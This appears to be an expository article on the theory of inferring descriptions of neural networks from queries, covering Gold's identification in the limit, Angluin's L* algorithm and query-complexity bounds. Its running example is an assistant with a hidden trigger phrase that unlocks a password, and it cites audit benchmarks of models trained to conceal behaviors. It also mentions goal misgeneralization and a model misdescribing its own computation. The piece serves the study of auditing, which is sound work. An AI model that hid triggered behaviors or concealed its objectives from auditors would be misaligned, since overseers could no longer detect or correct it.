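# Theoretical limits on inferring high-level models of a neural network's behavior from queries

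## What it means to infer a description of a network from its behavior

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes from many numerical settings, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights, so no one writes rules for what the network should do or has a specification of what it does. To get something like a specification, an investigator can feed the network chosen inputs, record the outputs, and write a short description that predicts the outputs on other inputs. Computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what algorithms can learn from which kinds of data, has examined this sort of inference for more than half a century, mostly for machines far simpler than neural networks.

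The problem is now practical because AI systems do some of the experimenting. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) introduced the automated interpretability agent, a language model that picks inputs for an unknown function, runs the function on them, revises its hypothesis and ends with a description in words or code. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an agent tries "tree", "happiness" and "car" on a simulated neuron, gets a high response to "car", tests other forms of transport, and concludes that the neuron responds to road travel and not to air or sea. Other agents work inside the network, such as HYVE, from *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026). HYVE proposes a role for one component, writes down which result would refute the proposal, intervenes on the component, and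 starts again if the result refutes the proposal.

An alignment audit uses similar agents for the narrower task of finding out whether a model has objectives or behaviors that its developers did not intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models for practice audits, each trained to have one of 14 behaviors and not to admit to it. Flattery, one of the 14, appears in ordinary conversation, but a secret geopolitical loyalty may appear only when a relevant subject comes up, and an investigator who never raises that subject will see a normal model.

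### The target, the learner and two kinds of query

The target is the system under investigation, and the learner is whoever or whatever investigates it. Most of the theory treats a network as a function *f* from a set *X* of inputs to a set of outputs. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes this function as a chain of layers. Layer *i* turns its incoming numbers *a* into *g*ᵢ(*A*ᵢ*a* + *B*ᵢ), where *A*ᵢ and *B*ᵢ hold the weights and offsets and *g*ᵢ is a fixed non-linear function. A learner with black-box access sees only *f*(*x*) for each *x* it tries. A learner with white-box access can see and change the weights and the intermediate values, called activations.

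Many of the sharpest theorems concern a simpler kind of model, the finite automaton. It has finitely many states, changes state as it reads symbols one at a time, and accepts or rejects the whole sequence. A Mealy machine instead gives an output at every step. Researchers have long used such machines to describe networks. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the practice to work in the 1990s that sorted the internal states of a recurrent network (one that reads its input in sequence) into classes and modelled its decisions as a finite automaton.

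Suppose an assistant holds a password. It refuses requests for the password until a particular phrase has appeared in the conversation, and after that it hands the password over on request. It answers everything else normally. If each message counts as one symbol, this assistant is a Mealy machine with two states, and all of its behavior fits in a small table.

| State | Message | Output | Next state |
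|---|---|---|---|
| guarded | request for the password | refusal | guarded |
| guarded | the phrase | ordinary reply | open |
| guarded | anything else | ordinary reply | guarded |
| open | request for the password | the password | open |
| open | anything else, or the phrase again | ordinary reply | open |

If the phrase is three words long and the vocabulary has 1,000 words, there are 1,000³, or one billion, possible phrases. A machine that reads word by word needs four states instead of two, because it has to keep track of how much of the phrase it has just read. It is still a tiny machine, and anyone who knows the phrase can describe it completely in a couple of sentences.

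Real networks can have exceptions like this one. Jagielski and colleagues point out that a two-layer network 3*k* units wide can output zero on all but at most a *p*⁻ᵏ fraction of its inputs, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. For images with 8-bit pixels, *p* is 256, so a width of nine units (*k* = 3) is enough to confine a behavior to one input in about 16.8 million.

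A learner can use a membership query to find out what a target outputs on one chosen input. With an equivalence query, the learner asks whether a proposed description is exactly right and receives either a yes or a counterexample, which is an input on which the description and the target differ. Angluin studied both, along with several other kinds of query, in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). The word "membership" comes from the case where the target is a set of strings, *L*\*, and the learner asks whether a string *x* belongs to it. In this notation, which *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) also uses, an equivalence query tests whether *L*(*h*) = *L*\* for a hypothesis *h*, and a counterexample is any string that belongs to exactly one of the two sets.

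In the assistant example, an equivalence query is more powerful than a membership query. If an investigator proposes "it always refuses" in an equivalence query, the reply has to be a conversation that contains the secret phrase, so one query reveals it. An investigator can make membership queries by running the assistant and reading its reply, but each checks only one conversation. No one is available to answer equivalence queries about a deployed network, because that person would already have to know everything it does.

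### When a description counts as faithful

Write *h*(*x*) for the output that a person using the description would predict on input *x*. The description is exactly faithful if *h*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*. It is approximately faithful, with error ε on a distribution *D*, if

Pr₍ₓ ∼ D₎[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)] ≤ ε.

A learner that works from random samples can always draw an unrepresentative sample, so theorems about approximate faithfulness usually include a second number, δ, which bounds the probability that the learner's description has error greater than ε. This is the "probably approximately correct", or PAC, standard. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) applies it to automata learned from neural networks, where δ bounds the chance of accepting an automaton that is wrong on more than an ε fraction of the distribution. The two symbols sometimes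 have different meanings. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) deals with real-valued outputs, for which requiring an exact match would be too strict. It calls two models *f* and *g* (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set *S* if |*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*)| ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ over *S*. In this definition, ε limits the size of an error and δ limits the share of inputs with a larger error.

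The accuracy of a description depends on the input distribution *D*. Suppose a model reveals a password only if the conversation opens with a secret three-word phrase. The description "it always refuses" is wrong in one conversation in a billion if the opening words are drawn uniformly at random, but wrong every time if the conversations come from a thief who has learned the phrase. The tree-automata work samples its inputs uniformly, which is mathematically convenient, but the users of a real system do not type uniformly random strings. Natural inputs cluster in a small part of the input space, which is why Jagielski and colleagues consider agreement on natural data a much easier goal than agreement everywhere. For the same reason, a good score on natural data is weak evidence of agreement on other inputs.

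Descriptions in words pose a further difficulty because someone has to decide what they predict. Schwettmann and colleagues gave a second language model the description and three input-output pairs, only one of them from the target function, and asked it which pair matched. Some of their functions have exceptions, such as one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. The description "country to capital" omits that exception but still passes a test item where the choices are Germany–Berlin, Germany–Europe and ruby–red. The benchmark also grades whether the description names the region where the function departs from its rule.

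Outside such benchmarks, there may be no known correct description to grade against. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's descriptions of network components with descriptions published by human experts. The experts had labeled one component of the small language model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token (roughly, the word) just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 examples, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of them, so on that sample, grading the agent against the expert label would have penalized the better answer.

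"Faithful" has another common meaning in this literature. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez uses it for an explanation that describes what happened inside the model. The definitions above concern only outputs, so a description can meet the exact standard without covering the model's internals.

### Copy, description, mechanism, objective

An investigator might want a copy of the network that reproduces its outputs, a short description of its behavior, an account of its internal mechanism, or the objective behind its behavior. People confuse these goals, but achieving one does not achieve the next.

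Security researchers call copying a model "model extraction", and Jagielski and colleagues explain why even a perfect extraction from queries cannot guarantee recovery of the original weights. In a network built from the common ReLU units, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and offset by some *c* > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* leaves the behavior unchanged. So does reordering the neurons or adding a dead one. A perfect copy of the assistant would also have the phrase buried somewhere in its weights, and its owner would be no closer to knowing the phrase. The owner could now inspect the copy's internals, which is one reason attackers want copies, but those internals need not be arranged like the original's.

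A correct description, in turn, leaves the mechanism open. Anthropic's language model Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing out the steps, and "it adds the two numbers" describes this well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports what the company's researchers found inside: one path estimates the rough size of the sum, another works out the last digit, and the two combine. Asked how it got the answer, Claude describes carrying the 1, as a schoolbook would. So the investigator could have had a correct description and the model's own account of itself and still have been wrong about the mechanism. (Anthropic adds that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the two paths are probably not the whole story either.)

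Knowing the mechanism is useful because it can support predictions about untested inputs. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same compact circuitry for ordinary sums and for questions like "What month is six months after August?" As long as that circuitry controls the output, there is some reason to expect correct answers to new questions of the same type, and a stronger reason than a list of past successes would give.

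Researchers disagree about how much detail a mechanism should include, and the best-known example is now interpreted differently than when it first appeared. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add modulo 59, where counting restarts at 0 after 58. The networks typically place each number *a* on a circle at angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/59. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles, and its score for a candidate answer *c* is cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which peaks at the right answer. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it averages the two points instead, and the score has an extra factor |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, so it shrinks when the two points are nearly opposite each other. For a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, against about 75%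 for the Clock formula. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told the two algorithms apart.

That looked like one behavior with two mechanisms. Then *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argued that both are versions of a single abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a band of candidates, and the bands overlap at the right one. The paper compares the two versions to a standard search procedure written with either a linked list or a queue. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) went further. It compared whole groups of neurons across hundreds of circuits and concluded that the two designs do not yield distinct circuits at all. The 2023 result is therefore no longer a clear example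 of two mechanisms. The description "adds modulo 59" did not help settle the argument, and whether two networks share a mechanism seems to depend partly on the level at which one describes them.

Finally, understanding part of a network's mechanism may not reveal its objective. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) describes a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese. The network pursues several goals depending on context, and sometimes it heads for the top-right corner instead of the cheese. Eleven of its internal channels track the cheese's location, and replacing their activations with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changes the network's route. Someone who knew only about these channels could easily conclude that the network's sole goal is to reach the cheese.

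Behavior can mislead about objectives in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" predicted the same success on every training level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes, more radically, that no objective measure of goals exists and that attributing a goal to a system only reports how well a formal model fits it. That may go too far, since moving the coin distinguished two candidate goals using behavior alone. Still, the argument is a fair warning that "the objective" may not refer to a single fact about the network.

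### What a learner would need to know

Suppose an investigator asks the assistant for the password after a thousand different three-word openings and is refused every time. These refusals are consistent with an assistant that always refuses, and also with one that makes an exception for a single phrase among the 999,999,000 still untried. A description is identifiable when the evidence one could gather rules out every other description, apart from those that differ only in ways that do not matter for the purpose. The assistant's phrase is identifiable because some conversation would expose it. However, an investigator who cannot move the coin cannot identify whether "get the coin" or "go right" is the correct description.

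Another question is how many queries and how much computation the inference requires. A learner may have enough answers to single out one description, but finding that description may still take too much computation to be practical.

A learner can reach the correct description without being able to know that it is finished. Suppose a second assistant really does refuse every time. An investigator who guesses "it always refuses" after the first reply is right, and stays right however long the questioning goes on. But after a thousand refusals, that investigator has the same record as a colleague who tried the same openings on the first assistant and wrongly made the same guess.

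## Identification in the limit: being right eventually without knowing it

The investigator who guesses "it always refuses" after one reply, and happens to be right, has succeeded in a sense that E. Mark Gold made precise in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967). Gold wanted to model how someone could learn to speak a language. Speakers cannot write out all the rules of their own language, so a learner has to work from examples and revise its guesses as more arrive. The model treats any set of strings over a fixed alphabet as a language, so it also covers sets such as the openings after which an assistant reveals its password.

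The learner starts with a class of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives an endless stream of data and names a candidate after each item. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right. Gold studied two kinds of stream. A text lists every string in the target at least once, in any order, and no other strings. An informant lists every possible string, each labeled as inside or outside the target.

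A learner identifies a language in the limit if, on every stream for that language, it eventually settles on a single correct description. It identifies a class if it does this for every language in the class. The difficulty comes from requiring the same learner to succeed on the whole class. As Johnson (2004) points out in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, any single language is trivially learnable, because a learner that always names that language will be right on every stream for it.

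### What positive examples cannot settle

Gold's best-known theorem is that no learner can identify, from text, a class that contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. For any given learner, the proof builds a stream on which that learner fails. Let the infinite language consist of the strings *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ and so on.

1. Show the learner *s*₁ over and over until it guesses the language {*s*₁}. If it never does, the stream is a complete text for {*s*₁}, and the learner has failed on that language.
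2. Once it guesses {*s*₁}, show *s*₂, and then alternate *s*₁ and *s*₂ until it guesses {*s*₁, *s*₂}. A learner that never gets there has failed on {*s*₁, *s*₂}.
3. Carry on with *s*₃, *s*₄ and the rest. A learner that passes every stage has now seen a complete text for the infinite language, but it named a new finite language at every stage, so it never settled.

The argument assumes nothing about the learner's memory, computing power or biases. It relies on how the candidate languages are related: each finite language in the proof is contained in the next, and the infinite language contains them all. By contrast, an infinite class of languages that have no strings in common is easy to identify, however complicated each language is. Johnson cites cognitive scientists who mistakenly took the theorem to concern unbiased learners or languages with complicated grammars. The regular languages,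 which are the ones that finite automata recognize, include every finite language and many infinite ones, so no learner can identify them from text.

An investigator could end up in this position by working only from incident reports. Suppose a company records the openings after which its assistant disclosed the password, but not the openings after which it refused. The reports will eventually include an incident that an overly narrow description does not cover, but they will never contradict an overly broad one, such as "any opening will do", because the evidence against it would be a refusal.

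In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which classes escape the problem. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, give the condition in terms of tell-tales. A tell-tale for a language *L* is a finite set *T* of strings from *L* such that no language *L*′ in the class satisfies

*T* ⊆ *L*′ ⊊ *L*.

In words, no smaller candidate inside *L* contains all of *T*. Once the learner has seen every string in *T*, it can guess *L* without risking that the target is a smaller language inside *L*. A learner with unlimited computing power can identify the class if and only if every language in it has a tell-tale. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) uses the condition in this form. A learner that has to be a computer program also needs a procedure that lists the members of each tell-tale,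 though the procedure does not have to indicate when a list is complete.

One class that meets the condition consists of the sets *L*ᵢ, where *L*ᵢ contains all positive multiples of a positive whole number *i*. The single number *i* is a tell-tale for *L*ᵢ because if *i* belongs to some *L*ⱼ, then *j* divides *i*, so *L*ⱼ contains every multiple of *i* and cannot be a smaller language inside *L*ᵢ. The learner guesses the multiples of the smallest number it has seen so far. If the target is *L*ᵢ, its guess is correct from the moment *i* appears.

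Gold's class fails the tell-tale condition because its infinite language has no tell-tale. Any finite set *T* of strings from that language is itself a language in the class, and it contains all of *T* but is a proper subset of the infinite language. Without the infinite language, the class would meet the condition, since every finite language is its own tell-tale. The learner could then guess the set of strings it has seen.

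Whether a class is identifiable from text can depend on a seemingly minor detail of its definition. Angluin considered patterns built from letters by joining pieces and repeating them. If "repeat" means one or more times, the class is identifiable from text, because any given string belongs to only finitely many of the languages. If "repeat" means zero or more times and the alphabet has at least two letters, the class is not identifiable. Someone choosing a notation for describing a system's behavior would be unlikely to guess that this choice determines identifiability.

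### Labeled data and identification by enumeration

Gold's theorem about text does not apply directly to an investigator who can query a network, because the answers to membership queries include refusals as well as disclosures. An informant supplies the same kind of data, except that with queries the investigator picks the inputs. Gold showed that a learner with an informant can identify even the class of context-sensitive languages, whereas no learner can identify the much smaller class of regular languages from text.

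The method is called identification by enumeration. Suppose a program can list the candidates as *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and so on, each a total computable function, meaning that some program computes its output on every input. After each labeled example, the learner guesses the first function on the list that agrees with all the data so far. If the target first appears in position *z*, at most *z* − 1 wrong candidates come before it. Each of them disagrees with the target on some input, and the learner permanently discards the candidate once that input appears. The data can never eliminate the target, so the learner reaches it and stays there.

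The same procedure fails on text. A candidate that properly contains the target may come before it on the list. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) explains that the learner would then stay on that candidate forever, because every string in the stream is consistent with it.

Enumeration covers a great deal. All finite automata, all Mealy machines and all neural networks of a given architecture with weights of finite precision fit on such a list. But no program can list all the total computable functions and nothing else, and no computable learner identifies that whole class. To see why, imagine a learner that did, and feed it the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on of a function that the adversary makes up along the way. At any point, the adversary could continue with zeros forever or with ones forever. These are two different computable functions, so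 the learner cannot stick to its present guess on both. The adversary searches for a run of zeros or a run of ones that makes the guess change, adds that run to the function, and starts again. Each search ends, so the resulting function is total and computable, and the learner changes its mind about it infinitely often. (Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Recursive Functions*, survey the large body of work on what computable learners can do with subclasses.)

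The two negative results have different causes. The total computable functions are countable, so a learner with access to an uncomputable list of them would succeed by enumeration. An ordinary learner therefore fails for lack of computing power, even though its evidence is sufficient. Learning from text fails because the evidence is inadequate, and extra computing power would not help.

Letting a learner choose its inputs does not enlarge what it can identify in the limit, because an informant eventually presents every input and the learner can wait for the one it wants. The choice does affect how long the learner has to wait, which is the subject of learning with chosen queries.

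### No signal at the moment of success

Gold's model does not require the learner to know when it has converged, and this carries over from text to queries. Suppose openings can be of any length, and the candidates are "it always refuses" and, for each opening *w*, "it refuses except after *w*". A learner can guess "it always refuses" until it sees a disclosure, then name the opening that caused it. This identifies every candidate with at most one change of mind.

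If the assistant discloses the password, the learner sees the disclosure and knows the answer for certain. If the assistant always refuses, the learner's first guess was right, but no finite record of refusals can establish that. Unfortunately, an auditor would most like to certify this second case, in which the bad behavior never occurs.

Lange and colleagues state that, in general, it is undecidable whether the learner has reached its final hypothesis. A stricter criterion, finite identification, requires the learner to announce when it is done and to be right. The assistant class is not finitely identifiable, because any learner that announces "it always refuses" after *n* openings would make the same announcement about some assistant with an exception. The PAC standard avoids this problem but requires assumptions about where the inputs come from.

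### Language models and the return of positive examples

Recent work has revived Gold's setting for language models, because much of their training text consists of examples of language without examples of what is wrong. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether a learner that cannot identify a language could still produce new strings from it, and proved that it can for every countable list of infinite languages.

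Arithmetic progressions of integers show that a learner can sometimes generate new elements of a target without being able to identify it. Let the class contain every progression that goes up forever from some starting point and every progression that is infinite in both directions. A learner that sees 4 and 7 can safely output 10, 13, 16 and so on, because any progression in the class that contains 4 and 7 also contains those numbers. However, it cannot identify the target, because an adversary can keep the stream going upward until the learner guesses a starting point, then reveal a lower number, and repeat this forever.

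The general algorithm is similarly cautious. At each step it looks at a longer initial part of the list and picks out the candidates that are consistent with the data and lie inside every earlier consistent candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these critical. The critical candidates are nested, each inside the one before, and after some point the target is always among them. The algorithm outputs a new string from the last critical candidate it has found. Once the target is among them, this last candidate is either the target or a subset of it, and the algorithm doesn't have to determine which.

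The drawback is that the output may come from an ever smaller part of the target. That would be a serious defect in a description of a network, which should cover what the network does and not just a safe part of it. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), among others, found in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that generating with breadth is harder than generating at all, and in some versions as hard as identification. The positive theorem is therefore of limited use to an investigator who needs a full description.

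Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied the same framework to false statements. In their model, the set of true statements, *K*, is one of a countable list of possible "worlds", and *G* is the set of statements a language model produces. A detector sees true statements one by one. It can check whether any statement belongs to *G* or to any of the listed worlds, but it cannot ask whether a statement is true. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether *G* ⊆ *K*. Karbasi and colleagues proved that such a detector exists exactly when the list of worlds is identifiable from text.

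One half of the proof is straightforward, because a learner that identifies *K* can compare more and more of *G* with its current guess and will eventually find any false statement. For the other half, suppose a detector exists. The learner gives the detector each candidate world consistent with the data, as if it were a model's output. The detector will eventually flag every candidate that is too large, which is the one kind of mistake that text cannot expose. The learner then guesses the first consistent candidate that has not been flagged.

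(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the multiples of *i*, and say that no detector exists for that class. This is a slip. The class has tell-tales, so it is identifiable, and by their own theorem a detector exists. The theorem is unaffected, and Gold's class would have served as the example.)

Detection becomes possible for every countable list if the detector also receives false statements, labeled as such. It reports a hallucination once some statement labeled false turns up in *G*, and otherwise reports none. A report of hallucination is final, but a report of none always stays provisional, the same asymmetry as for the investigator with the password. Karbasi and colleagues see the result as theoretical support for training with human feedback. The support is fairly weak, since the theorem assumes correct labels that eventually cover every statement, and real labels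 are few and sometimes wrong. The theorem also leaves open how many labels a detector would need.

In this setting, the detector can query the language model as much as it likes but has no way to find out what is true. The theorem therefore limits judgments about the truth of a network's outputs, not descriptions of those outputs.

*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) adds a harmful language *H* to the target *K*. The stream contains labeled examples of both, and the learner has to produce new strings that are in *K* but not in *H*. The harmful examples help less than an informant would, because a string that appears as an example of *K* may later appear as an example of *H*, and no label marks a string as harmless.

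The first theorem is that no learner can identify the safe part of *K* in general. The proof reuses Gold's chain for the harmful language. *K* is the set of all integers. The harmful candidates contain the even numbers from zero up, plus −1, or −1 and −2, and so on. One further candidate contains every negative number. Each time the learner settles on a candidate, the adversary reveals one more negative number as harmful.

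Safe generation is at least as hard as ordinary identification. A safe generator that worked in every case would let a learner compare two candidates *A* and *B* by asking for strings that are in *A* but not in *B*. If *A* lies inside *B*, the generator cannot supply one. The learner could then put smaller candidates before larger ones and avoid getting stuck on a language that is too big. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also show that safe generation becomes possible if every candidate for *K* has infinitely many strings outside every candidate for *H*. They conclude that narrow definitions of harm are easier to satisfy than expansive ones, which is plausible. An auditor with a reliable judge of whether any given string is harmful is in a better position than their learner.

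### Why cost is what matters for a real network

These impossibility proofs all require infinitely many possible strings, but a real network with a bounded context accepts only finitely many. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens has about 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs. If its numbers have finite precision and it always gives the same output on the same input, its behavior is a finite table. An investigator could in principle try every input, write down the table, and know that it was complete, so the model's behavior is trivially identifiable in the limit.

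The answer is useless because even a billion queries a second for a billion years would cover only about 3 × 10²⁵ inputs, leaving almost all of the table blank. The table would be even larger for a system that saves notes and reads them later, because its behavior can depend on far more text than fits in one context.

Identification by enumeration has the same problem. If the learner lists descriptions in order of length, a description of 1,000 bits, roughly 125 characters of plain text, can have about 10³⁰¹ shorter ones ahead of it. A single example may eliminate a huge number of these, but Gold's criterion does not guarantee this or limit how long the learner may stay wrong.

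Even the positive result about generation has this weakness. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation*, showed that for some simple classes of formal languages, the number of examples a learner needs can exceed every computable bound. Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit*, have begun to study learners with limited memory, restricting the targets to languages that an automaton with at most *s* states can recognize. The number of chosen queries needed to learn an automaton also depends on its number of states.

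## Exact learning with membership and equivalence queries

In 1987, Angluin published an algorithm called L\* that learns any finite automaton exactly. The number of questions it asks is polynomial in the number of states and in the length of the longest counterexample, which means that it grows no faster than some fixed power of those two numbers. L\* needs a teacher who can answer both membership and equivalence queries. Once the teacher says yes to an equivalence query, the learner can stop, and unlike Gold's learner it knows that it is right. Researchers have since found faster algorithms, but these depend on the same kind of teacher. (The name L\* has nothing to do with the earlier use of *L*\* for the target language, which is plain *L* from here on.)

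### Telling states apart from outside

The learner can observe which words the target accepts, but not the target's states. A state affects only how the target handles the rest of the input, so two states differ only if some continuation is accepted from one and rejected from the other. Two prefixes *u* and *v* are equivalent if, for every suffix *w*, the target's language *L* contains both *uw* and *vw* or neither. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, which *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) gives as the basis of L\*, states that a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest automaton for the language has one state for each class.

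One suffix can prove that two prefixes lead to different states, but a learner with no other information would have to try every suffix to prove that they lead to the same state. L\* therefore treats prefixes as equivalent until it finds a suffix that separates them.

The learner records the answers to its membership queries in an observation table. The table has a row for each prefix in a set *S* and for each one-symbol extension of those prefixes, and a column for each suffix in a set *E*. The entry for prefix *s* and suffix *e* is 1 if *se* belongs to *L* and 0 if it does not. At the start, *S* and *E* each contain only the empty word, ε.

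The table is closed if every extension has the same row as some prefix in *S*. When an extension *sx* has a new row, the learner adds *sx* to *S*. The table is consistent if, whenever two prefixes in *S* have the same row, appending any symbol to both gives two extensions with the same row. Suppose *s*₁ and *s*₂ have the same row, but *s*₁*x* and *s*₂*x* differ in the column for *e*. Then the suffix *xe* separates *s*₁ from *s*₂, and the learner adds *xe* to *E*. As *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) explains, closedness ensures that every transition leads to a state of the hypothesis, and consistency ensures that this state is unique.

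The learner can build an automaton from a closed and consistent table. Each distinct row of *S* becomes a state. The row of ε is the starting state, the rows with a 1 in the ε column are the accepting states, and reading *x* in the state for *s* leads to the state for *sx*. The learner submits this automaton in an equivalence query. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the learner adds it and all its prefixes to *S*, fills in the new entries, and checks the table again. *On Learning Nominal Automata with Binders* (2019) describes this loop in full.

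### A complete run

Let the target accept the words over {*a*, *b*} in which the number of *a*'s is divisible by three.

1. The learner asks about ε, *a* and *b* and gets 1, 0 and 1. No prefix in *S* has the row 0, so the table is not closed, and the learner adds *a* to *S*. The new extensions *aa* and *ab* both get 0. The table is now closed, and it is consistent because the two prefixes in *S* have different rows.
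2. The first hypothesis has two states. It starts in the accepting one, stays there on *b*, and moves to the rejecting one at the first *a*, with no way back. It therefore rejects every word that contains an *a*. The teacher says no and gives the counterexample *aaa*.
3. The learner adds *aa* and *aaa* to *S*. In the single column ε, *a* and *aa* have the same row, 0. But with one more *a* they become *aa*, which gets 0, and *aaa*, which gets 1. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds the suffix *a* to *E*.

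The second column separates the two prefixes. The first four rows below belong to *S* and the other five are extensions.

| Prefix | Suffix ε | Suffix *a* |
|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 |
| *a* | 0 | 0 |
| *aa* | 0 | 1 |
| *aaa* | 1 | 0 |
| *b* | 1 | 0 |
| *ab* | 0 | 0 |
| *aab* | 0 | 1 |
| *aaaa* | 0 | 0 |
| *aaab* | 1 | 0 |

The table is closed and consistent again, and *S* has three distinct rows: (1,0), (0,0) and (0,1). In the new hypothesis, each *a* moves the machine to the next of three states, with the third leading back to the first, and each *b* leaves the state unchanged. The teacher accepts this hypothesis. After asking about 14 different words and making two equivalence queries, the learner has a machine that is correct on all of the infinitely many possible words, though a person still has to work out from the diagram that it counts *a*'s in threes.

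### Why every counterexample adds a state

The lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* give a short proof that a counterexample always reveals a state missing from the hypothesis. Let *w* be a counterexample of length *m*. For each *i* from 0 to *m*, the learner finds the state the hypothesis reaches after the first *i* symbols of *w*, replaces those symbols with the prefix that represents this state, and asks the teacher whether the resulting word is in the language.

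For *i* = 0 the word is *w* itself, so the teacher gives the target's output on *w*. For *i* = *m* the word is the prefix for the state the hypothesis reaches on *w*, and the teacher's answer matches the hypothesis's output on *w*, which is wrong. The answer must therefore change between some consecutive values of *i*. At that step, two prefixes lead to the same state in the hypothesis although the rest of *w* separates them, so one of them belongs to a new state.

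On the counterexample *aaa*, the hypothesis is in the state of *a* after both the first and second symbols. The learner therefore queries *a* followed by *aa*, which the target accepts, and *a* followed by *a*, which it rejects. The hypothesis was wrong to treat *aa* like *a*, because the suffix *a* distinguishes the two. The original L\* finds this conflict less directly, by adding every prefix of the counterexample and then checking consistency.

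The table never has more distinct rows than the smallest automaton for *L* has states, because two prefixes that lead to the same state get the same answer on every suffix. If that automaton has *n* states, the learner receives at most *n* − 1 counterexamples and makes at most *n* equivalence queries, including the last one, which confirms the hypothesis.

A similar count gives the number of membership queries. Each new suffix separates prefixes that had the same row, so *E* never has more than *n* members. Repairs to closedness add at most *n* − 1 prefixes to *S*, and each counterexample adds at most *m*, where *m* is now the length of the longest one. So *S* has at most *n* + *m*(*n* − 1) members. With *k* symbols in the alphabet, the table has at most

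(*k* + 1) · (*n* + *m*(*n* − 1)) · *n*

entries, which is about *kn*²*m* for large values.

The factor *m* can be large because the teacher need not pick short counterexamples. If the teacher had returned a word of 300 *a*'s in the run above, L\* would have made membership queries on 905 words to learn a three-state machine. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire noticed that the learner can use binary search to find the step where the answer changes, and then needs to add only one suffix. That takes at most nine membership queries for the 300 *a*'s, and at most 23 for the whole run. TTT, which Malte Isberner and colleagues published in 2014, combines this search with a decision tree that limits queries to those needed to tell states apart. It also shortens the long suffixes that long counterexamples produce, and uses on the order of *kn*² + *n* log *m* membership queries. However, as the survey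 *Model Learning* (2019) points out, L\*'s larger table leads to fewer wrong hypotheses and so to fewer equivalence queries, which are harder to get answered than membership queries.

No algorithm can do much better than *kn*² in the worst case. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, proved that if a learner makes *q* membership queries and receives *e* counterexamples, then for some machine with *n* ≥ 3 states and *k* ≥ 2 inputs

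*q* + (⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1) · *e* ≥ (*k* − 1) · ⌊*n*/2⌋ · (⌈*n*/2⌉ − 1).

Their proof uses machines with (*k* − 1)⌊*n*/2⌋ transitions that could each lead to any of ⌈*n*/2⌉ states. For each transition, the learner may have to rule out all but one of these states with separate membership queries, or use an equivalence query.

### What each kind of query can do alone

Without equivalence queries, a learner that doesn't know a limit on the automaton's number of states can never be certain which automaton it is querying, since infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of answers. Knowing a limit makes identification possible in principle, but usually impractical. Edward Moore posed the problem of identifying a machine from experiments in 1956, gave an exponential method, and proved that no method can avoid exponential growth.

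An automaton with *n* + 2 states can work like a password check, accepting a single binary string of length *n* and rejecting everything else. Angluin showed that a learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find the string, because each membership query rules out only one candidate. For a 42-state machine, that is about 1.1 trillion queries. The bound is the same if the teacher also answers equivalence queries but says only yes or no. Equivalence queries therefore help the learner by returning counterexamples, and an auditor gains very little from being told only that a proposed model is wrong.

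The assistant with the three-word phrase is a machine of this sort. With membership queries alone, a learner may have to try all billion phrases. After one counterexample, it needs on the order of *kn*² more membership queries, or about 16,000 for *n* = 4 states and *k* = 1,001 symbols (counting the request for the password as one symbol).

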